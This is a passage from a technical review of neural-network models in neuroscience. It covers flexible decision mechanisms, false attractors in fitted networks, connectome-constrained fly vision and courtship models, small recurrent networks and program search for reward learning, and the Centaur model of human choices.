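Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, whose authors include Mante and Sussillo, treat the competing mechanisms as ingredients that a brain can combine. They assume a line attractor whose direction does not change with the cue. A pulse i then has a final effect of s·i, which must be larger when the pulse is relevant. If Δ stands for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average, the change has three parts:

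Δ(s·i) = Δs·ī + s̄·Δi⊥ + s̄·Δi∥

In the first part, the selection vector changes. In the other two, the input changes, either at right angles to the choice line or along it. The two-variable model can produce each part separately:

| What the cue changes | When relevant | When irrelevant | Difference at first | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | s = (1, 1), i = (1, 1) | s = (1, −1), i = (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
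| Input, at right angles to the line | s = (1, 1), i = (1, 1) | s = (1, 1), i = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input, along the line | s = (1, 1), i = (1, 1) | s = (1, 1), i = (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Only a change along the line immediately affects the choice direction. With either of the other two changes, the difference between contexts grows as activity settles.

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, and most of them relied mainly on changing the selection vector, as the network of Mante and colleagues had. They also worked out how to build networks with any mixture of the three parts. These networks performed the task and produced averaged paths like those recorded in monkeys and rats. A trained network's resemblance to the brain therefore did not show that the brain also relies mainly on changing the selection vector. Even a thousand trained networks can miss solutions that fit the data, because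 the training procedure favours some solutions over others. The same caution applies to the 200 networks of Langdon and Engel.

To measure the timing in animals, the researchers trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks, about 40 per second. Each click came from the left or the right and was high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to report which side had produced more clicks, and in others whether more clicks were high or low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and estimated how a single click moved activity along the choice direction in each context.

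The effect of context appeared almost at once in some rats and developed gradually in others. The timing could also differ between location and pitch in the same rat. The theory predicts a matching difference in behaviour. If context acts slowly, it has little time to enhance or cancel a click just before the decision, so it should matter less for late clicks than for early ones. If context acts at once, it should matter equally for both.

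The neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated (r = −0.73, with two measurements per rat). The researchers expected this because slow neural effects should make context matter less as the decision approaches. The number of neurons per rat ranged from 54 to 2,047, so some of the apparent differences between rats must be measurement error. But random errors are unlikely to have produced the correlation, because the researchers used clicks from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and clicks from the second half for the behavioural one.

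The experiment shows that rats with similar performance differ in how quickly context acts. It does not fully identify each rat's mechanism, because the measurements cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the input at right angles to the line. Very fast recurrent activity could also look like a change in the input. Even so, averaging over the rats would have described a mechanism that some may not use. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* notes that most studies still treat such differences as noise and average them out.

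### Why the labels depend on the coordinates

Pagan and colleagues classify Langdon and Engel's idealised circuit as a pure change of input at right angles to the choice line. Langdon and Engel, however, found a selection vector in their networks, which they regard as a local description of the inhibition. Part of the conflict comes from whether researchers represent a unit's activity as its total input or as the firing rate after the nonlinear function is applied.

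A claim that the brain changes its inputs rather than its recurrent dynamics needs to specify its coordinates, because the answer can depend on whether a unit's activity is measured as total input or as firing rate. If the cue inhibits a colour unit so strongly that colour can no longer make it fire, the colour signal still arrives at full strength when measured as total input, but the unit's influence on the rest of the network has changed. When activity is measured as firing rate, the input has changed, because the colour signal no longer affects the unit. Mante and colleagues used total input, which according to Pagan and colleagues made it impossible to observe a change of input in networks of this kind.

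### Attractors created by missing neurons

Mante and colleagues found line attractors in a task-trained network, where they had access to every unit. Other researchers look for attractors in networks fitted to neural recordings. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that these networks can have attractors that the real circuit lacks, because they are fitted to recordings of only a small fraction of its neurons.

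The researchers used a teacher-student design. The teacher, which stands in for the brain, is a simulated network with known connections. The student is a network fitted to the activity of only some of the teacher's neurons. They can then compare the student's mechanism with the teacher's.

Two teacher networks each added up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its activity to the next, so the memory lasts only as long as activity takes to travel down the chain. Student networks fitted to 5 per cent of each teacher's neurons reproduced the activity of those neurons very well, but both students were line attractors. Each had one direction in which activity decayed more than 64 times more slowly than in any other, whereas the chain had no such direction.

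A chain of two neurons shows where the error comes from. The upstream neuron excites the downstream one, neither excites itself, and both receive random noise. The downstream neuron's activity lasts longer than its own leak would allow because it keeps receiving input from the upstream neuron. If a researcher records only the downstream neuron, the student has just one neuron and can match this activity only by exciting itself. The formula of Qian and colleagues gives the student a self-excitation of 1/3. With two unrecorded neurons upstream, it is 7/15, and as the chain grows it approaches 1, the value at which the student would be a line attractor with perfect memory.

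The false attractors came from teachers with strongly one-way connections. When the teacher had symmetric connections, the student had a line attractor if and only if the teacher did. In nonlinear networks, the consequences can be worse. If a unit's true feedback weight is 0.8, then dx/dt = −x + tanh(0.8x) and activity always returns to 0. If a fit overestimates the weight as 1.2, 0 becomes unstable and two false attractors appear near ±0.66. In larger nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues found false fixed points and false rhythms that repeat forever. The false rhythms appeared with all four fitting methods they tried, and adding hidden units to the student did not solve the problem.

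Accurately predicting recorded activity is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has an attractor. Researchers often make the problem worse by choosing the smallest model that captures most of the variance, because a small model cannot contain a long chain. Recording more neurons should help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) likewise concludes that very sparse recordings can seriously distort the reconstructed dynamics. Information about wiring may help too. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports that, in a simulated zebrafish, an unconstrained model relied on false recurrent activity, while a model given information about which connections existed between two groups of neurons recovered the sign and relative strength of those connections.

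This criticism applies to models fitted to the recordings of Mante and colleagues, including the latent circuit, because the recordings missed most of the relevant neurons in the monkeys. It does not apply directly to the line attractor in their task-trained network.

### Experiments that could separate the mechanisms

Brief pulses of evidence can distinguish an immediate effect of context from a gradual one. To separate the two gradual mechanisms, an experimenter could bypass the senses and stimulate the prefrontal neurons with the same pattern in both contexts. In the two-variable model, a push of (0, 1) has a final effect of 1 when motion is relevant. If the cue changes the selection vector, the same push has an effect of −1 when colour is relevant. If the cue changes only the sensory input, the effect is 1 in both contexts. The stimulation would have to change the neurons' firing rates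 by the same amount in both contexts, or the problem of coordinates would arise again.

Recordings from sensory areas would help show whether a signal weakens before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues found no consistent change in the motion area MT of one monkey. Other studies have found evidence of early filtering, and Pagan and colleagues consider the question open.

Langdon and Engel's account makes more specific predictions. Weakening the inhibition that the cue triggers should let the irrelevant signal affect choices, and stimulating along the circuit's motion direction should shift choices more than stimulating along a decoder's direction. Both predictions held in the trained network. In an animal, the first test would require finding and weakening the right connections, and the second would require controlling the activity of many individual neurons.

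Stimulation could also distinguish a line attractor from a chain. A push along a line attractor should persist until new input arrives, while a push to one stage of a chain should pass through the remaining stages and disappear. Qian and colleagues note that other researchers have begun such tests in the hypothalamus, where a fitted model had suggested a line attractor for aggression. They do not yet know how precisely experimenters must target the stimulation to tell the two mechanisms apart.

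## Fly networks constrained by wiring and by silenced neurons

In most of the networks described so far, a hidden unit was not matched to any neuron until researchers found one that resembled it, as they did with the retina network's units and real interneurons. Another approach assigns each unit to a neuron or cell type before training. Silencing a unit in the model then corresponds to silencing that neuron or cell type in the animal.

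The fruit fly is well suited to constraining artificial neural networks with biological data. Its neurons fall into named types that recur from fly to fly, electron microscopy has mapped the connections among many of them, and geneticists can silence one type at a time. One group used the wiring to fix a network's connections, and another used silenced neurons to fix what a network's units do.

### A motion detector built from a wiring diagram

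A connectome maps which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It leaves out how fast each neuron responds, how easily it becomes active and how strong a single synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the connectome's connections and trained it to set these missing properties.

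Their model covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion-vision system. The researchers assembled the wiring of a small patch from two data sets and repeated it across 721 columns, which correspond to the facets of the eye. This gave 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The voltage h of neuron i follows

τᵢ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(hⱼ) + vᵢ + lᵢ

where τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds, f turns negative values into zero, vᵢ is the resting voltage and lᵢ is the light input. The weight of each connection is

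wᵢⱼ = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

The connectome gives the number of synapses, and data on the cells' transmitters and receptors give the sign. The strength per synapse is unknown but the same for every connection between the same two cell types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 cell could be stronger than either. That leaves 734 free parameters: 604 strengths, 65 response times and 65 resting voltages (one large cell type counts as two).

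The researchers trained the model, without using neural recordings, to estimate how each part of the picture moves in clips from an animated film. A decoder computed the estimate from only the neurons' current activity. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the fly network had to make that comparison itself.

### What the wiring contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task and compared them with recordings from 26 published studies. The median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was known, and the single model that did best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that the main inputs to these cells do not distinguish directions of motion.

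To find out which information mattered, the researchers trained further models with some of it removed:

| What the model receives | Prefers brightening or darkening | Distinguishes directions of motion | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and signs but no synapse counts, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
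| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The wiring and the signs of its connections are almost enough to determine whether a cell prefers light or dark. Detecting motion also depends on timing, which the connectome does not contain, so the model had to be trained on the task to find suitable response times.

These comparisons all used results that physiologists already knew, so the model's new predictions are a stricter test. For example, it predicts that TmY3 cells respond to moving bright edges. These cells receive no input from cells known to detect motion, so they might belong to a separate motion pathway.

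### Fifty models that disagree

T4 cells come in four subtypes, which prefer upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion. In real flies, T4c prefers upward motion. In the ensemble, it preferred upward motion in one group of models, downward motion in another and no direction in a third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was less than half a per cent higher in the downward group than in the upward group.

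The two preferred directions come from two versions of the same mechanism. A T4c cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its receptive field and slower inhibition from Mi4 cells above the centre. An upward-moving bright edge reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving bright edge triggers the inhibition first, and this cancels the excitation. Mi9 cells inhibit T4c from below, but in real flies they prefer darkening. In the downward-preferring models, Mi9 preferred brightening and Mi4 preferred darkening, so bright edges triggered inhibition from below instead of above.

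This kind of disagreement is useful because one measurement can answer several questions. Keeping only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion leaves models that also predict the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

Without such a measurement, choosing between models is harder. Lappalainen and colleagues suggested ranking models by their error on the task, because T4 and T5 cells and their inputs were more realistic in models with lower errors (r = 0.60). Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained ensembles under nominally identical conditions and found that the group of models with the lowest error did not reliably have the tuning measured in flies. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder the groups, which is not surprising when the averages differ by 0.02.

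The published median predictions also make the individual models look better than they are. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) checked the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 released models. Only 190 of the 400 were within 45 degrees of the direction found in flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten best-ranked models, 51 of 80 were correct. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), including Lappalainen, edited the weights of two trained models to create a hybrid with the correct preferred direction for every subtype. This is a sensible way to get a better model of the fly, but the hybrid's directions are no longer predicted from wiring and task alone.

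Dhawan also silenced the outputs of all T4 and T5 cells. This eliminated most of the response to moving stripes in 40 of the 50 models, but two models still handled at least six of eight test clips correctly. The silencing also removed eight of the decoder's 34 input types, so the failures may be partly due to the decoder. The two exceptions are more informative because they show that even a model with the fly's wiring can detect motion without output from T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors.

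### How many neurons to record

The one-unit networks in the section on decisions show why knowing a network's wiring may not be enough to predict its activity. Their activity died away when feedback was weak and settled at one of two stable values when it was strong. The strength of the feedback depends on both the neuron's connection to itself and its gain, which is how steeply it responds to input. A connectome does not include the gain, so the same wiring could produce either behaviour, and recording the neuron would show which.

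Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in large networks. They used a teacher-student design like that of Qian and colleagues, but gave the student the teacher's connections. The student lacked only the single-neuron parameters, such as gains and biases. The researchers adjusted these until the student reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and then compared the remaining neurons in the two networks.

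Two of the teachers had connections from real connectomes. One was a circuit that controls movement in the fly larva, and the other was the adult fly's head-direction system, or compass.

The student predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance after fitting only a small number of recorded ones. A student without the connectome did not, which fits the false attractors that Qian and colleagues found.

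The minimum number of recordings needed to constrain a circuit depends on the dimensionality of its activity, roughly how many independent patterns the activity combines, and not on the number of neurons. Activity in the compass, for example, mainly follows the direction in which the fly is heading, so recording a few neurons might constrain the circuit even if it had ten times as many cells. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most informative to record.

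This is encouraging for experimenters, who cannot record every neuron. But a student that shares its teacher's equations has an advantage over any model of a real fly. Lappalainen and colleagues' model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond), so even the best values of its 734 parameters may not reproduce the fly's activity.

Sparse wiring also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with simulated networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained new networks on the same task, giving them the same connections but not the connection strengths, and using no recordings. The median correlation between corresponding neurons was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the median above 0.9 at every density. The fly model is somewhere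 between the cases with and without strength estimates, because synapse counts indicate relative strengths only within a pair of cell types.

### Training with silenced units

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) studied the LC neurons, which carry visual signals from the fly's optic lobe to its central brain. They silenced 23 of the 57 identified types in males, one type at a time, and filmed the males courting females. They used no wiring diagram for individual neurons.

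The network has three parts. A convolutional network processes about the last 300 milliseconds of what the male saw, reconstructed from the positions of the two flies. Its output passes through a bottleneck of 23 units, one for each silenced neuron type. The third part predicts the male's movements and song from the activity of those units.

Before training, the units are interchangeable, and the researchers arbitrarily assign each one to a cell type. The assignment becomes meaningful through knockout training. When the training data come from a male with silenced LC6 neurons, the researchers set the LC6 unit to zero and adjust the remaining network to predict that male's behaviour. They do the same for the other silenced cell types, such as LC10a.

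Knockout training removes some of the degeneracy that ordinary training leaves. In the first section, silencing the second hidden unit distinguished network A from network B. If silencing the corresponding neurons in an animal left its response to a brighter left spot unchanged, knockout training would favour A.

The network predicted behaviour in film frames left out of training and captured how average behaviour differed between males with different silenced neuron types. The training data included all 23 kinds of silencing, so these results don't test whether the network can predict the effects of a new kind. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports the harder test of leaving out a perturbation altogether, using networks fitted to recordings from cortex. Standard recurrent networks fitted ordinary trials best but poorly predicted the effects of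 using light to alter the activity of particular cells. A network with realistic connections between cell types predicted these effects better.

Cowley and colleagues' best evidence comes from recordings that were not used to train the network. They measured activity in five LC types while males watched moving spots and a simulated female, then tested how well the unit assigned to each type predicted its responses, without fitting a mapping between them. For the simulated female, the units explained about 35 per cent of the variance that a perfect model could explain, significantly more than in networks with the same design trained without knockouts.

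When the researchers instead used a weighted sum of all 23 units to predict each type, the figure rose to about 65 per cent. The network therefore contained much of the missing information, but not in the unit named for that type. The mismatch may have arisen partly because the recorded males were held still by the head, whereas the males in the training data were courting.

The trained network suggests that courtship depends on combinations of LC types rather than on one type for each visual feature. Most of its units responded to a mixture of the female's size, position and rotation. The flies' behaviour partly supports this. Silencing any single type had less effect than blindness, although males with silenced LC10a neurons failed to start chasing. The detailed account of what each unit encodes is less certain, because it comes from only one of ten networks with different starting weights,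 chosen because it best predicted both behaviour and the neural recordings.

Knockout training can also miss what some neuron types do. In simulations, it identified types whose silencing changed behaviour. But if two types can substitute for each other, silencing only one may change nothing, and the training data will not show their roles. Silencing both together would show them, and Cowley and colleagues propose experiments with combinations of types chosen by the model.

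### Whether the real wiring beats shuffled wiring

Several recent papers use models built from a connectome to argue that the fly's particular wiring matters. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), for instance, reports that networks with the measured wiring recognise colours, shapes and numbers of objects better than randomised networks with the same numbers of neurons and synapses.

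The difficulty is that someone has to choose the unmeasured parameters. If modellers adjust them until the real wiring works and then reuse them for shuffled wiring, the real wiring has an unfair advantage. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared this practice with two alternatives in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate odours with reward or punishment. The table shows how much more accurately the model remembered odours with real wiring than with altered wiring:

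| Part of the wiring altered | Parameters tuned for real wiring only | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately, within limits set by recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reward and punishment signals | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Outputs of the odour-coding Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The first claim holds in every comparison, but the second reverses depending on what share of the active Kenyon cells belongs to one subtype. When that share is about 44 per cent, as imaging suggests, the model with real wiring fails to learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model is faulty, and we can learn little about the fly from whether it performs better or worse than a model with shuffled wiring.

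Liu also mirrored the wiring of the motion-vision model. The mirrored version should be able to detect motion about as well as the original, and Liu constructed parameters with which it nearly did. But with parameters taken from the real wiring, it scored worse than a spatially shuffled version in all 50 models.

The wiring diagram is also uncertain. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared nine versions of the compass circuit from four flies. Changing how synapses were detected and filtered in the same fly could alter the wiring about as much as switching to another fly, and could stop a trained model from working.

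Good performance on a task is weak evidence about what a brain does when training can adjust every connection in the model. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with the wiring of a whole fly brain that learned sums such as 38 + 45. It had one adjustable strength per connection, compared with one per pair of cell types in the motion model. Its success shows that the wiring is flexible enough for addition, but is not evidence that flies add.

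### Predictions in living flies

A simpler model shows that wiring can sometimes be enough to make accurate predictions without training. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons. They used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and predicted transmitters to set whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation accurately predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which neurons a fly needs to extend its proboscis towards sugar.

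A newer model connects the nerve cord to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. Mason McGill, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, described it in a conference talk covered by a Chinese news report, 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. When the simulated fly walked left or right, neurons descending from its brain had activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons in the simulation also made the walking fly turn. Researchers would have to activate the same neurons in real flies to test whether they have the same effect.

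Visual illusions test whether the motion model responds as flies do. Flies turn when shown a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps, but much less when T4 and T5 are silenced. In Dhawan's simulations, none of the 50 models gave the fly's response to both the pattern and its reverse, although the brightness values were not calibrated to the original experiment. The models did better on reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern seems to change direction when its light and dark areas swap between frames. Many reversed direction as flies do, but so did convolutional networks without fly wiring, so this match does not confirm the model's circuit.

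Garcia-Duran and colleagues used reverse-phi to make a new prediction. They trained a decoder to judge from T4 and T5 activity whether an approaching object would hit the fly, and then searched for surface textures that made it miss a collision. They traced the failures to a simple comparison between neighbouring points, one nearer the centre of the expanding image and one further out:

g = inner(earlier) × outer(now) − outer(earlier) × inner(now)

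Each value is the brightness relative to the average. If a bright edge moves outwards, the inner point is +1 first and the outer point is +1 later, so g is 1 and indicates expansion. If light and dark swap between those two times, the outer point is −1, so g is −1 and indicates contraction. Textures designed without the network, only to make g negative, also fooled the decoder. Whether flies have the same weakness could be tested by covering approaching objects with these textures and counting how often the flies fail to escape.

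## Small networks fitted to animal and human choices

Cowley and colleagues could name the units in their fly network because they had silenced the matching neurons. Researchers who study learning often have only a list of an animal's choices and the rewards that followed. Several groups now use neural networks to work out from such lists how past rewards shape the next choice.

### The classical learning rule

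In a two-armed bandit task, a rat chooses again and again between a left and a right port, and each port delivers rewards with a probability that changes over time. A standard model is Q-learning. It keeps a value Q for each port, which is a running average of the rewards from that port, and after each choice it updates the value of the chosen port:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the rat gets a reward and 0 if it does not, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.3, a value of 0.5 moves to 0.65 after a reward and to 0.35 without one. A second formula turns the two values into the probability of going left:

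P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_left − Q_right)))

where β sets how consistently the rat follows the values. If β is 3 and the right port's value is 0.5, the rat goes left 61 per cent of the time after the reward and 39 per cent of the time without it.

The modeller fits only α and β, and both have a plain meaning. But *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* lists behaviour that such models don't easily explain. For example, single past events can have a disproportionate effect, and choices can depend on the overall range of rewards.

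A large recurrent network can learn such patterns because its hidden units can store anything about the past that helps predict the next choice. With enough data, it usually predicts better than the classical rule. However, the update of each hidden unit typically depends on many other units, so nobody can write a short rule for any of them.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, made the network so small that they could examine all of it. They fitted separate networks to individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. In reversal learning, the better option changes without warning. In two-stage tasks, a choice usually leads to one of two intermediate states, and the state determines the chance of a reward. These are the main data sets:

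| Subjects | Task | Units needed for the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 monkeys | Reversal learning | 2 |
| 4 rats | Two-stage | 2 |
| 17 mice | Two-stage, with changing links between choices and states | 4 |
| 1,010 people | Reversal learning with three options | 5–20 |
| 918 people | Four options with drifting rewards | 5–20 |
| 1,961 people | Two-stage, with a choice at each stage | 5–20 |

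In the animal tasks, the small networks outperformed more than 30 classical models at predicting choices and did about as well as larger networks. In the human tasks, networks with two to four units outperformed every classical model with the same number of changing variables. The gains were statistically reliable, although Ji-An and colleagues call some of them "numerically modest".

A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model. Testing on trials left out of the fitting keeps the extra parameters from being an automatic advantage, but the networks need 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the classical models. The people had completed only 150 to 200 trials each, so the researchers trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the probabilities that the large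 one predicted. In a mouse task, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, a small network trained this way may reflect other people's habits as well as those of the person it is meant to describe.

### Reading the strategy from a plot

In a one-unit network, a single number describes the animal's state. Ji-An and colleagues use L = ln[P(A)/P(B)], which is positive when the animal prefers option A and negative when it prefers B. They plot the change in L on each trial against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome.

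A simple one-variable version of the classical rule shows what to look for. Suppose L moves 30 per cent of the way towards 3 after A brings a reward, towards −3 after B brings one, and towards 0 after any choice without a reward:

| Current L | Change after a reward for A | Change after no reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Each column gives a straight line. Its steepness is the learning rate, and it crosses zero at the fixed point, where the preference would settle if the same outcome kept recurring. An animal that used Bayesian inference to work out which option was currently better would produce a different plot, because it would treat a failure of A like a success of B, and a surprising reward would barely change a firm belief.

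The plot for one monkey mostly resembled the classical rule. Failures moved the monkey towards indifference, and unexpected rewards changed its preference a lot. But the lines were curved, so the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was. When the preference was strong, failures of A and B also had different effects, which suggests a tendency to repeat choices. None of the classical models included these features.

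In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in the classical rule. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.8, the other has a value of 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.3. After a choice that brings no reward, the classical rule lowers the first value to 0.56, whereas drift at the same rate would lower it to 0.68. After many failures, the classical rule would make the monkey prefer the other option, but the drift would only make it indifferent. When Ji-An and colleagues added the drift to the classical model, the model predicted choices nearly as well as the network. This is a good use of a small network because it produces a rule that works without the network.

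They also applied the plots to a network trained to maximise rewards in a two-stage task. Earlier work had taken the network's behaviour as evidence that it planned ahead using a model of the task. Its plot looked more like that of Bayesian inference, and differed from the plots of animals doing the same task.

### Charging the network for information

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, start with more variables than they expect to need and make the network pay for using them. Each of five variables has its own small network that updates it. Every variable, and every input to an update, has to pass through a noisy channel called a bottleneck, which turns a value z into a random number with mean mz and variance v. Training adjusts m and v and charges

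cost = ½(m²z² + v − 1 − ln v)

If m = 0 and v = 1, the output is pure noise and the penalty is zero, so the bottleneck is closed. If m = 1 and v = 0.01, a value of 1 passes through almost unchanged and the penalty is about 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the total penalty, so a bottleneck stays open only if the information it passes reduces the prediction error by more than λ times its penalty.

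The researchers first tested the method on simulated animals whose rules they knew. When the animal used Q-learning, two of the network's variables stayed open, and each changed only after choices of one option, as the two option values in Q-learning should. A second simulated animal tracked its average reward in one variable and its preference in another. The network recovered this structure too, including the influence of the first variable on the second. These tests are convincing, but they used a lot of data (1,000 sessions of 500 trials), and the true rules were simple enough to suit the method.

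The researchers then fitted networks to 20 rats. With λ at 0.003, the networks predicted choices about as well as the best hand-made model of these data, and with λ at 0.001 they did slightly better and matched a standard recurrent network. For one rat, Miller and colleagues show what happens as λ falls:

- At 0.03, one variable combined seeking rewards with repeating earlier choices.
- At 0.01, a second, slower variable handled only repetition.
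- At 0.003, a third and much slower variable changed how the other two were updated.

The number of variables is therefore partly the researcher's choice. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at each value of λ and inspecting them all.

Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to monkeys playing matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. The networks fitted the monkeys' choices better than classical models did. They represented the behaviour as a mixture of long-term habits, such as repeating choices and following rewards, and short-term strategies to counter the opponent.

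### Searching for a short program

Another approach is to search directly for a readable model instead of interpreting a network. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly edit short programs that predict a subject's next choice. A separate procedure fitted each program's parameters, such as learning rates, and the search continued from the programs that predicted best. The resulting programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best hand-made models.

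Many of the same researchers improved the search in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026). They first looked for the most accurate programs, however long, and then for simpler ones that kept at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the gain over a hand-made model. They scored accuracy by the geometric mean of the probabilities a program gave to the subject's actual choices. A program that gave one choice 0.9 and the next 0.4 would score √0.36, or 60 per cent. The table shows the most accurate programs' average lead in percentage points:

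| Data | Lead over the hand-made model | Lead over recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | 0.50 | Not significant |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-stage task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Programs can therefore predict about as well as recurrent networks, but the most accurate ones were long, repetitive and hard to follow. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity with Halstead effort, which depends on how many different operations and variables a program uses and how often it uses them. The Q-learning update, for example, scores about 84 if brackets aren't counted. The most accurate programs scored about 13 times as high as the hand-made models. Programs that had to keep only half of the gain in accuracy scored 59 per cent as high as the hand-made models. The researchers understood these programs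 easily, but often could not fully understand the ones that kept 90 per cent of the gain.

For humans, the search produced a surprising rule in which the value of the chosen option becomes the latest reward, as if the learning rate were 1, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. If people follow this rule, the latest reward should encourage them to repeat a choice, but earlier rewards should encourage switching, because they affect only the average, which raises the values of the other options. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the data, but finding it in a new experiment would be stronger evidence.

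Readable code can still mislead. The researchers first thought the programs fitted to human choices updated the chosen value gradually, as the classical rule does. They had to remove parts of the code to discover that overwriting the value was enough. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also warns that searches guided by language models inherit biases from the models' training data, so a familiar name such as "learning rate" may reflect the scientific literature more than the animal's behavior.

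### Size, prediction and readability

The three methods give the reader different things to interpret:

| Method | What the reader gets | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | A plot of how each outcome changes the state | Naming the pattern and writing it as a rule |
| Disentangled recurrent network | A few variables, a list of what influences each, and a curve for each update | Choosing λ and deciding what each variable means |
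| Program search | Commented code with named variables | Choosing a length and checking which lines matter |

Plots are easiest to read when a network has one or two units. For larger networks, Ji-An and colleagues summarise the changes with a linear regression, which can hide curves like those in the monkey's plot. The disentangled network handles several variables better, but its update curves are hard to draw when many inputs stay open. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that both kinds of network depend on a design fixed in advance, which limits the mechanisms they can discover. Programs are less restricted and easier to combine with existing theories, so they seem the best choice for producing a rule to test. A small network is still a useful check because it can reveal a pattern that the language model would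 not write into a program.

### Centaur, a model of 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) prioritized covering many tasks over making the model easy to interpret. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters. They trained these weights on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next response from the instructions and their earlier choices.

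For participants left out of the training, Centaur predicted better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for the original Llama. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent. Centaur also did better in experiments outside its training data:

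| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The comparison between Centaur and cognitive models is less fair than it looks. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of cognitive model parameters to all the training participants, though researchers normally fit these models to each individual. Centaur could adapt to each new person by reading that person's earlier choices. In the task with three options, the cognitive model also reused parameters from a task with two, and its error was close to the 1.10 of random guessing.

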